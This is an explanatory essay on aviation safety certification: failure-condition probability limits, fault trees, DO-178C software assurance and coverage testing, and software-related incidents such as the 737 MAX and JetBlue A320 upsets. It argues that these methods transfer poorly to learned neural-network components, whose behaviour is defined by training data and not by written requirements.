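# Why aviation's safety record is hard to transfer to machine learning

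## How safe is flying, and what failure rate must an aircraft system meet?

Airliners are among the most reliable machines people use, and those who expect AI to become dependable often cite them as proof that engineers can make a complicated technology very safe. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Goodloe credits civil aviation with an exemplary safety record and argues that systems built with machine learning must offer the same level of assurance as the systems already flying.

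Here, AI means a learned component, which is a part of a system (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written requirements. Conventional software is code that people write to meet stated requirements. A learned component can serve as a controller, which turns measurements such as speed and height into commands to the engines or control surfaces, or as a perception system, which turns raw sensor data such as camera images into a description of the surroundings. Either role requires verification, which means showing that the finished product meets its requirements. How demanding verification has to be depends on both the rate at which airliners have accidents and the rate at which their systems fail, which people easily confuse.

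### What the accident record counts

The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, compared with an average of 1.27 for 2021-2025. Eight of the 51 accidents were fatal, with 394 deaths on board, and two crashes (Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342) accounted for more than three quarters of those deaths. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021-2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012-2016. The rate for 2025 alone was worse than the five-year average, at one per 4.8 million, but fatal accidents are so few that a single year's rate is weak evidence of a change in safety.

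IATA counts an event if it happens on a commercial flight by an aircraft of at least 5,700 kg and either kills someone or causes major structural damage. The damage threshold is $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's hull value, whichever is lower. IATA has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005, so the count has gradually come to include less serious damage, and safety has improved somewhat more over the long run than the raw rates show.

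The most common accidents of 2025 were tail strikes (the rear of the fuselage hits the runway), landing gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Many such accidents happen without any equipment failure, as when a pilot raises the nose too steeply or a truck hits a parked aircraft. Airport facilities contributed to 16% of the year's accidents, and rigid obstacles near runways probably made some otherwise survivable accidents fatal. Airlines registered in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights, about fifty times the rate of 0.16 for those in North Asia. The fleets differ, and turboprops were involved in 71% of the African operators' accidents, but manufacturers sell the same certified designs around the world, so much of the gap presumably comes from airports, maintenance, training and oversight.

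*CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, an equipment rule that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes with guidance on how to meet it, names crew performance and error as significant factors in a majority of accidents to large aeroplanes. The guidance also credits crews with a positive contribution to safety, because they can assess a changing situation and decide what to do. An accident rate therefore includes accidents that people caused on aircraft whose systems all worked, and excludes accidents that people prevented after a system failed. Using the airline record as a benchmark for a learned controller means comparing the controller with machines supervised by trained pilots.

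### The grades of failure condition

Separate documents cover the failure rates of aircraft systems. The United States and the European Union each have a rule numbered 25.1309 for the systems of large aircraft. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), amended its version through *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. The amendment brought the American rule close to the European one, in which EASA had made the corresponding changes in January 2020. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), replaced a text from 1988. It describes one acceptable way of complying, and a manufacturer may propose another. A European proposal, EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026), includes an item on safety assessment standards, but EASA chose only mature and uncontroversial subjects for it, so the limits below look unlikely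 to change.

Both regulators base the rule on a few definitions. A failure is an event after which a part no longer works as intended, whether it stops or does the wrong thing. An error is a human mistake, whether by crew or mechanics or in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but the regulators do not count them as failures, which matters a great deal for software. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, caused by any combination of failures and errors.

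Failure conditions with no effect on safety, such as the loss of the in-flight entertainment, have no limit. The rest fall into four grades.

| Grade | Typical effect | Term in the guidance | Limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
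| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to be relied on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The verbal definitions came before the numerical limits, and an example makes them easier to grasp. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 60,000 hours in its life, would fly 60 million hours in all. A major failure condition at its limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour would happen about 600 times across the fleet, so many aircraft would never have one. A hazardous condition at 10⁻⁷ would happen about six times. A catastrophic condition at 10⁻⁹ would have a 6% chance of happening at all before the last aircraft retired. This matches the verbal definition of an "extremely improbable" condition as one that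 nobody expects to occur in the whole life of the type.

The limits are averages over a typical flight. The FAA allows a tolerance of a factor of three on the hazardous and catastrophic limits because data on component failures are seldom precise enough for a tighter one. It requires no calculation for minor failure conditions.

Engineers assign the grades early in a project, during a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, they work out what would happen if it were lost or went wrong. At the level of the whole aircraft, the answer does not depend on how the function is implemented. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that is dangerous near the ground. The software may be complex, but seen from the outside, the system can fail in only three ways: false alerts, misleading information, or no prediction. A neural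 network doing the same job would be even harder to understand, but it would fail in the same three ways. Those failures would have the same effects on the aircraft and so receive the same grades.

The grade also depends on what the pilots can do about a failure. If the failure is easy to recognise and the remedy does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the crew carries it out correctly. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so the calculation leaves out the chance that a pilot misreads the warning. A function can therefore get a milder grade because a pilot is there to respond when it fails. If the pilot is removed, as some plans for learned controllers propose, the grade may have to rise.

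### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹, one per billion flight hours, looks like the product of deep statistical work. Its derivation takes four lines, and EASA sets them out in its guidance:

1. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. About a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷. A new design should do no worse.
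3. Nobody can tell whether a design meets that total until someone has analysed every system on the aircraft numerically. To get round this, assume that an aircraft has about one hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions.
4. Share the total equally among them: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each.

According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority worked out the 10⁻⁷ total for Concorde in the 1960s. The authority at first set no figure for individual catastrophic conditions, because the design was supposed to prevent any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure was. During certification, the authority found that adding up every hazard was onerous and somewhat impractical, so it allotted a fixed 10⁻⁹ to each catastrophic condition instead. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values since.

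Every input here is a round number, and EASA says that the figure of 100 catastrophic conditions was "assumed, arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would meet the limit for each one but exceed the original 10⁻⁷ total by a factor of three. The historical accident rate is also out of date. If an average flight lasts 2.5 hours, a length that the FAA uses in a worked example, then one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is one per 14 million hours, or about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour from all causes together. That is below the 10⁻⁷ that the derivation allows for system failures alone. Repeating the four steps with today's rate gives a limit of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. This is only a rough check, because "fatal" and "serious" are different categories and the share due to systems may have changed, but it suggests that airliners have done considerably better than the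 limits require.

The FAA's guidance states that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They apply to causes that engineers can treat statistically, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ counts for little if experience shows that the condition can occur. The FAA defends the old figures by arguing that aircraft designed under them, with considerable engineering judgement, have turned out acceptably safe. The number therefore works as a failure budget for the designer and a check on the design. Nobody measures it directly before an aircraft enters service, because a billion hours, at 2.5 hours a flight, is about ten years of flying by all the world's airlines.

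### No single failure

Rule 25.1309 also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic event, however unlikely that failure is. A valve that failed once in a trillion hours would still be unacceptable if its failure alone could bring down the aircraft. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail on any given flight and then show that the aircraft survives.

The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable and experienced person would dismiss them, but manufacturers can't use probability calculations to make that case. The FAA also counts several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, if the same fire can destroy two hydraulic pumps that sit side by side, losing both counts as a single failure. When one cause disables several backups, engineers call it a common-mode failure. The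 guidance lists many possible causes, including fluid leaks, excess voltage, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements or design.

### A small fault tree

Engineers often draw a fault tree to check a design against these requirements. They write the failure condition at the top and work down to everything that could cause it. They join events that must all happen with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities, provided the events are independent. If any one of several events would be enough, they use an OR gate and add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

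Suppose an aircraft needs commands from a flight-control computer to stay in the air. It carries two, A and B, and either can do the job alone. A flight lasts 2.5 hours. The top event is the loss of both computers, which can happen in two ways: both break down, or both lose electrical power because the main supply fails while the backup battery is already dead.

| Event | Failure rate per hour | Hours exposed | Probability |
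|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A fails | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Computer B fails | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Main power supply fails | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Backup battery is already dead | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 10⁻⁴ |

The two computers sit under one AND gate, which gives 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. The power supply and the battery sit under another, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An OR gate adds these to 8.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, about a third of the limit. Either computer alone would exceed the limit by a factor of ten thousand, but the pair meets it.

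The battery has a longer exposure because its failure is latent, meaning nobody notices it until mechanics test the battery, here every 100 hours. Latent failures are the main subject of the 2024 amendment. The FAA acknowledged that the older American rule did not stop it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden fault that needed only one more failure to cause a disaster. Hidden faults had also contributed to accidents and incidents in service. Where two failures can cause a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show that adding another layer of protection is impractical. The chance that the hidden fault is present must be no more than about 1 in 1,000, and the remaining risk with that fault present must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. The battery meets both numerical limits.

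A design can meet the overall limit and still fail another requirement. In a worked example from the FAA, the probabilities of seven combinations of failures add up to roughly 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit for catastrophic failures. One of the seven combines the failure of a very reliable part with a hidden fault that mechanics check for only every 1,000 hours. The chance that the hidden fault is present is 4 in 1,000, which is too high for the design to comply.

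If both computers in the invented aircraft took their airspeed from one shared sensor, its failure would mislead them both. That failure alone could cause the top event, so it goes directly under the OR gate. Even if the sensor's failure rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundredth of either computer's, the total would rise from 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to just over 10⁻⁷ per hour, about a hundred times the limit. A better sensor could bring the total down again, but the design would still break the rule against single failures. Multiplying the two computers' failure rates was valid only while their failures were independent.

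### Where software enters the tree

The two computers also share a program, which the tree does not yet include. The rate of 10⁻⁵ for each computer covers only hardware. Engineers estimate such rates from the service history of similar parts, using the period after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. Programs don't wear out. If a program contains a mistake, it is present from the first flight and does harm whenever a flight produces the inputs that trigger it. Given identical inputs, both computers will then go wrong at the same moment, just as they would if the shared sensor gave a false reading.

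In principle, a program has a probability of going wrong, which depends on how often real flights produce the fatal inputs, but no table of component data contains it. Regulators class a programming mistake as an error, not a failure. Manufacturers can find such errors in simple equipment by testing every state the system can be in. The FAA accepts that for complex systems this may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

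Both regulators accept a substitute called development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation until there is adequate confidence that the system meets its safety objectives. The more severe the possible failure condition, the more rigorous this work must be. For software, the FAA recognises the industry standard DO-178, which expresses the required rigour as a design assurance level. Level A is for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for software with no effect on safety. Each higher level requires more evidence of careful development and checking.

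In the example, each computer's hardware has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and its program has Level A. These cannot be multiplied or added, because Level A describes how much work went into finding mistakes, and there is no accepted way to convert it into a failure rate, whether 10⁻⁹ or any other. The total of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ therefore covers only hardware failures and assumes that the program is correct. A sceptic could fairly object that the best-known number in aviation safety leaves out software, which is among the most complicated parts of a modern airliner. Regulators can point to the service record in reply, but that record is for software developed in a particular way.

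A learned component would enter the tree at the same place as the program. Its trained parameters do not wear out, so the service history of electronic parts provides no failure rate for it either. Its level would depend on how bad its failure could be, given what it does on the aircraft. If a neural network took over calculating commands in the two computers, it would need Level A, and the evidence for Level A begins with written requirements that someone can check the code against.

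## How is conventional flight software shown to be safe enough?

The evidence for Level A follows DO-178C, a document that the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. It lists objectives, which are tasks to complete or properties to demonstrate, and developers must give the regulator records showing that they have met every objective for their software's level. Most objectives concern whether the program meets its requirements. The argument for why meeting the objectives should make an aircraft safe enough is only implicit in DO-178C, and researchers reporting to the FAA later wrote it out.

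### From a requirement to tested code

Reverse thrust slows a jet after landing and can be disastrous in flight. Suppose that a program decides when the pilot may use it. Its development would produce five linked items:

1. **System requirement.** The aircraft must not allow reverse thrust in the air. This comes from the engineers who design and analyse the whole aircraft.
2. **High-level software requirement.** The program allows reverse thrust only if the pilot has selected it and either the wheels are turning or the landing gear is carrying weight.
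3. **Low-level software requirement.** This adds whatever a programmer needs to know, such as which sensors to read and what wheel speed counts as turning.
4. **Source code.** A programmer writes it from the low-level requirement.
5. **Tests.** Each has an expected result, which the tester works out from the requirements and not from the code.

Developers record the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions, a practice called traceability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that every system requirement must lead forward to code and tests, and all code must lead back to a requirement. If a requirement has no code or no test, somebody forgot to implement or test it. Code with no requirement is extraneous, and certifiers object to it even if it works perfectly. Suppose a programmer left in a shortcut that allows reverse thrust whenever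 a maintenance switch is on. Every test might pass, because no requirement mentions the switch, but a reviewer tracing the code backward would find no requirement for the shortcut.

Some software requirements, such as how often the program reads the wheel sensor, don't come from a higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and developers must pass them to the safety engineers, who check that the requirements don't create a new hazard.

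All of this needs requirements precise enough to check. Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" when it states exactly what the system should do, usually as the output for a given input, because engineers can then also deduce which behaviour is wrong. The requirements must also be the right ones, and DO-178C offers little help with that. Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that the standard assumes somebody has already derived the software requirements from a safety analysis of the system, and that it does not cover the analysis itself.

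### What each level adds

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

At Level D, developers test the program against its high-level requirements, but hardly any objectives concern the low-level requirements or the source code. Level C adds most of the objectives for these. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B: the strictest coverage measure, and a check on any machine instructions added by the compiler that cannot be traced to the source code.

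Levels A and B differ more in independence, which means that someone other than the author of an item verifies it. Suppose an engineer misreads the rule for reverse thrust and thinks that the wheels must be turning and the gear must be carrying weight. They would probably write code that requires both conditions and a test that expects both, and the test would pass. A second person reading the same rule has a fair chance of understanding it correctly. At Levels C and D, independence applies only to quality assurance, which checks whether the team followed its own plans and standards.

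### Checking the tests

Tests written from the requirements can cover every requirement and still never run some of the code. To find that code, developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's logic the tests exercise. Statement coverage means that the tests run every statement in the program. Decision coverage means that every yes-or-no decision also comes out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds requirements for the conditions within each decision. Every condition must take both values, and the tests must show that each one can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

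In the example, the conditions are A (the pilot has selected reverse thrust), B (the wheels are turning) and C (the landing gear is carrying weight). The decision is "A and (B or C)", and four tests are enough.

| Test | A | B | C | Reverse thrust allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

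Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. A decision with ten conditions would need 1,024, but 11 are usually enough for MC/DC.

Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage, but both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the landing gear and written "A and B". Test 4 would fail, because the faulty program would block reverse thrust when it should allow it.

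MC/DC still misses some mistakes. If the programmer wrote a rule that requires exactly one of B and C to be true, all four tests would pass, yet the program would block reverse thrust on an ordinary landing, when the wheels are turning and the gear is carrying weight. Any sensible tester would include that case. Coverage is a way to check tests that people have derived from the requirements, and a poor replacement for those tests.

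Developers have to explain any code that the tests never exercised. They may have left out a test, or the code may do something necessary that the requirements omit. The code may also serve another version of the aircraft and be switched off in this one. If it is unintended, like the maintenance shortcut, they remove it. Coverage of a neural network would reveal much less because, as Goodloe notes, the branching in its code is so simple that tests cover it easily.

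### What "deterministic" means

Passing a test once is good evidence only if the program would do the same thing next time. Engineers call avionics software deterministic if the same inputs and internal state always produce the same outputs within a bounded time. Internal state matters because many programs store earlier data. For example, an autopilot that smooths its airspeed readings may respond differently to 250 knots after a gust than after steady flight, but it is still deterministic because the stored readings were different. The time bound matters because a correct elevator command can do harm if it arrives half a second late.

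Programmers give up some common techniques to make flight software deterministic, though determinism doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. Goodloe mentions two that conservative coding guidelines forbid: dynamic memory allocation, where a program asks for more memory while it runs, and recursion, where a routine calls itself. Both can exhaust the memory or take an unpredictable amount of time, perhaps only in circumstances that testers didn't anticipate.

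### Has certified software ever crashed an airliner?

People who hold up aviation as a model for AI often claim that certified flight software has never caused a commercial crash. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) says that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) made a similar claim about passenger service when more than 22,000 certified jets were flying, and called the result "comforting and surprising". Daniels, an avionics engineer who helped write DO-178C, has since put the claim more carefully. In *Correctness by Construction*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, Daniels says that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software implemented its requirements incorrectly, but that several fatal accidents happened when software correctly implemented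 unsafe requirements.

One of these was in Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 landed in the rain and ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. In the simplified account by Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, the software could allow reverse thrust only if the wheels were turning. The aircraft skimmed over the water on the runway, the wheels did not turn, and the software refused. Test 3 in the table above is much the same situation: the pilot has selected reverse thrust, the wheels are still and the gear carries no weight. The expected result is a refusal, so the program passes. The engineers had wanted to know whether the aircraft was on the ground, and had written a requirement about something that usually goes with it. (The A320 entered service in 1988, so its original software was older than DO-178B.)

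The Boeing 737 MAX is a far more serious case. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) describes its two crashes, which killed 189 people off Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both, a sensor falsely showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, which caused a function called MCAS to push the nose down. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 report on the first crash that MCAS relied on only one such sensor, and that the assumptions made during certification about how pilots would respond were wrong.

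Daniels found no evidence that the MCAS software violated its requirements. The engineers seem to have considered only a single activation, but MCAS could activate repeatedly until the tail surface was pushing the nose down as hard as it could. Even thorough testing against those requirements would have confirmed this behavior as correct.

The grade of the failure condition was also part of the problem, because counting on the crew to respond can lower the grade and therefore the design assurance level. In a reply in *Correctness by Construction*, another engineer says a team might choose Level C for that reason and later discover that the crew's recovery is "rather a fragile operation". The engineer knew of no rule that would require the team to revise the level.

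If these two crashes count as software failures, the record is two failures in ten years of airline flying, or roughly a billion hours, which is twice the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. The rate for the 737 MAX alone was much worse, because that type had flown only a small share of those hours. Not counting the crashes as software failures is defensible, since the programmers did what the requirements specified. But that distinction doesn't make passengers any safer, and anyone who cites the clean record as proof that certified software is safe should mention that it leaves out these crashes.

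### Two upsets that ended safely

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia, twice pitched nose-down without any command from the crew. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. In its final report in 2011, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained that one of the aircraft's three air data units had begun sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight-control computers ignored a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they treated it as valid data. They then pushed the nose down as if to prevent a stall.

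The bureau called this a design limitation in the algorithm that the developers' reviews and tests had not revealed. It knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours of A330s and the closely related A340s. One event in 28 million hours is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would be within the limit for a hazardous condition but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. However, a single event is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

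The pilots recovered the aircraft. A Boeing 777 crew had done the same in an earlier upset, which also happened off Western Australia after an air data unit failed. Daniels (2014) worries that such cases show that "we have previously relied less on automation than we have supposed". Part of flight software's apparent reliability comes from the crew's ability to take over from it.

In the second upset, the autopilot recovered the aircraft. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark dropped its nose while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the investigators' narrative in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident records. According to a notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the dive lasted 4-5 seconds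 and probably happened during a switch between the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. JetBlue's fault report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, attributes the fault to the second of the two ELACs.

Airbus attributed the problem to a software update, version L104, which airlines had been installing as part of an upgrade that Airbus calls "Safety Beyond Standard". Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), describes a vulnerability to solar flares in one model of the computer when it runs L104. Earlier versions were unaffected. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overstress the airframe. Regulators define that as a catastrophic failure condition, and Level A is meant for software that could cause one.

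The correction was quick. Airbus sent the alert on 28 November 2025, 29 days after the incident. The same day, EASA (2025) ordered airlines to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The FAA issued a matching order. Airbus (2025) estimated that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and reported in December that fewer than 100 still needed the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the US register might need the change, with three hours of work on each.

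New software can make a computer more sensitive to radiation, as Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1. The main defence is to have several channels do the same calculation and compare the results, so that the others outvote the corrupted one. Software can provide a second defence. In the Airbus A380's landing gear system, which Daniels worked on, the program kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the error and restore the value from another. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little of this software protection, but says this is a guess.

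The cause isn't settled. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary report in January 2026, and its investigation was still open in May. The only explanation the NTSB has given so far is Airbus's preliminary assessment, which identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. Passengers have sued, and AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers dispute the solar explanation and allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during switches between the computers. Both accounts could be partly right, because corrupted data might trigger a switch.

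The order of events surprised safety engineers. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025) found it flabbergasting that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The JetBlue case shows that a clean service record for one version can be weak evidence that the next is safe, even when the changes are small and the developers experienced. One incident with no deaths also led to a correction across the world's fleet within weeks, which shows a strength of aviation that has little to do with DO-178C.

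Less serious defects are fairly common. In 2019 the FAA issued a directive because an earlier ELAC version, L102, could let the nose pitch too far in some manoeuvres. In 2026 it investigated a defect in some 737 MAX aircraft that, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, could disconnect the automated flight guidance during an aborted landing. Johnsson (2026), in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*, reported in October that the agency had concluded the defect was not a safety hazard. But Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reported that it was one of many bugs that had led US airlines to put off updating the aircraft's flight management software.

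### Does the standard deserve the credit?

Nobody has shown publicly how much DO-178C reduces the chance of a failure. Daniels (2014) found no public data on how many defects remain in Level A software, or on whether the five levels differ at all. The paper's only comparison comes from Andy German, who reported in 2003 on automated analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport. German found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. Even code in the programming language with the lowest rate had one anomaly for every 250 lines. These results are less alarming given that many anomalies may be harmless and the two levels share nearly all their objectives, but they provide no evidence that Level A is worth its extra cost.

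Jackson makes a similar complaint about MC/DC. He calls it extremely costly and says studies have yet to substantiate its benefits. He would prefer developers to name the properties that matter most and argue directly, with evidence, that their system has them. Such an argument is often called a safety case. The computer scientist John Rushby agrees in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that a safety case can fit a particular system better than a general standard. But a safety case can be bad without anyone noticing. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

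Defenders of DO-178C can reply to critics of its theory that the results are excellent. If airlines have flown a billion hours without losing an aircraft to software that violated its requirements, the true rate of such losses is probably below three per billion hours for all onboard software combined. Software has also prevented accidents. Graydon and Holloway give the example of terrain warning systems, which stop crews from flying into the ground and are far too complex to build in simple hardware.

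They still find the argument from history unconvincing. Careful developers might both follow the standard and write safe software, without the first causing the second. Nobody has properly measured the correlation, which would be hard to do because the standard has gone through several editions and some assessors are said to be more lenient than others. A standard that worked for the simpler systems of the past may also work less well for new ones with more complex functions or more autonomy.

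Both sides have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. The record is good evidence that experienced companies, working to this standard under strict regulators, very rarely produce software that destroys an airliner by failing to meet its requirements, but it is poor evidence about which part of that arrangement is responsible. Daniels suggests having teams verify the same existing open-source software to different levels, then comparing the number of defects found at each level with the effort required. He warns that without such data, people who want to cut costs could drop an activity that matters.

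Graydon and Holloway list several ways a standard might work. Its requirements might act as a series of filters, each catching mistakes that the others miss. Developers might learn good practice from it, or it might keep incompetent developers out of the business or give certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. Some participants at their workshop thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. Which explanation is right matters for learned components. A company could assign its most careful engineers to a neural network, and a certifier could be just as strict with them, but it is much harder to see how anyone would trace each of the network's trained parameters to a requirement.

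## What makes a learned component different from conventional software?

The important differences between a learned component and conventional software are in what developers can write down, check and predict. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and engineers can make it do so within a bounded time. It is therefore mostly wrong to say, as many do, that conventional software is deterministic and AI is not. Zietsman, for example, writes that aviation's requirements break down for AI "because AI systems are non-deterministic".

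### Where randomness comes from

A neural network is a long calculation made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results to another number called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the right answers for a set of examples. After training, these numbers can stay fixed, and the calculation has no random step.

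Such a calculation can run as ordinary code. Engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA work on ACETONE, a tool that turns a trained network into C code suitable for certification. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tool to multi-core processors and analyses the longest time the code could take to run. A glossary in the trade publication The Air Current also says that a "frozen" model on suitable hardware may be deterministic.

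There are three main exceptions. The first is that chatbots vary their answers, because the software around the network picks each word, or part of a word, at random according to probabilities the network has calculated. Developers can switch this off by having the software always pick the most probable option.

Parallel arithmetic can also cause variation, because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server that handles many users' requests together may change the order of additions as the number of requests changes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

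Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested whether batching changes the output of a small language model that always picks the most probable word. When they ran the same text alone twice, none of the model's 32,640 choices changed. When they ran it in a batch of 32, 62 choices changed (0.19%), all of them near-ties between the top two words. With more precise 32-bit numbers, none changed.

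Small changes like these can add up over a long answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran language models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in 16-bit arithmetic and did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic. A flight computer that processes one image at a time and always adds in the same order would avoid the problem.

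The third exception is a model that keeps learning in service, because its weights change and the same input may produce a different output a month later. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by engineers from companies such as Airbus and Boeing, along with the FAA and NASA, recommends fixing the weights before an aircraft enters service and recertifying any later change.

Determinism is also less useful for a learned component than for conventional software. A deterministic network that passes a test on one image will pass again on the identical image, but a camera on a moving aircraft almost never takes the same image twice, so safety depends on what the network does with images that nobody has tested.

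### Data in place of requirements

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design for a camera system that finds the runway during an approach. A network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's corners and edges inside the box, and a geometric calculation gives the aircraft's position from them. A mistake in the first stage carries through to the others and, according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), could compromise the entire landing guidance system.

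The first stage has a simple high-level requirement, which is to draw a box around the runway whenever the aircraft is approaching one. The low-level requirement would have to specify which images contain a runway and where it is. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, contains more than three million numbers. A programmer might start with a long four-sided shape that has white stripes at the near end. They would then have to define a stripe in terms of brightness, allow for shadows, tyre marks and glare, and exclude roads and taxiways. Engineers turn to machine learning because they can't write a complete set of these rules. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains that training uses examples of inputs with their correct outputs to approximate a function that is hard to program directly.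 The component's behaviour then depends on both the data and the code.

Engineers can still write down the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. LARD 2.0 requires the aircraft to be between 280 and 6,000 metres from the start of the runway and within 3 degrees of its centreline, the runway to have the usual painted stripes, and the weather to be good. These conditions help, but they don't define "runway". The definition has to come from about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at 260 airports, generated with five mapping and flight-simulation programs.

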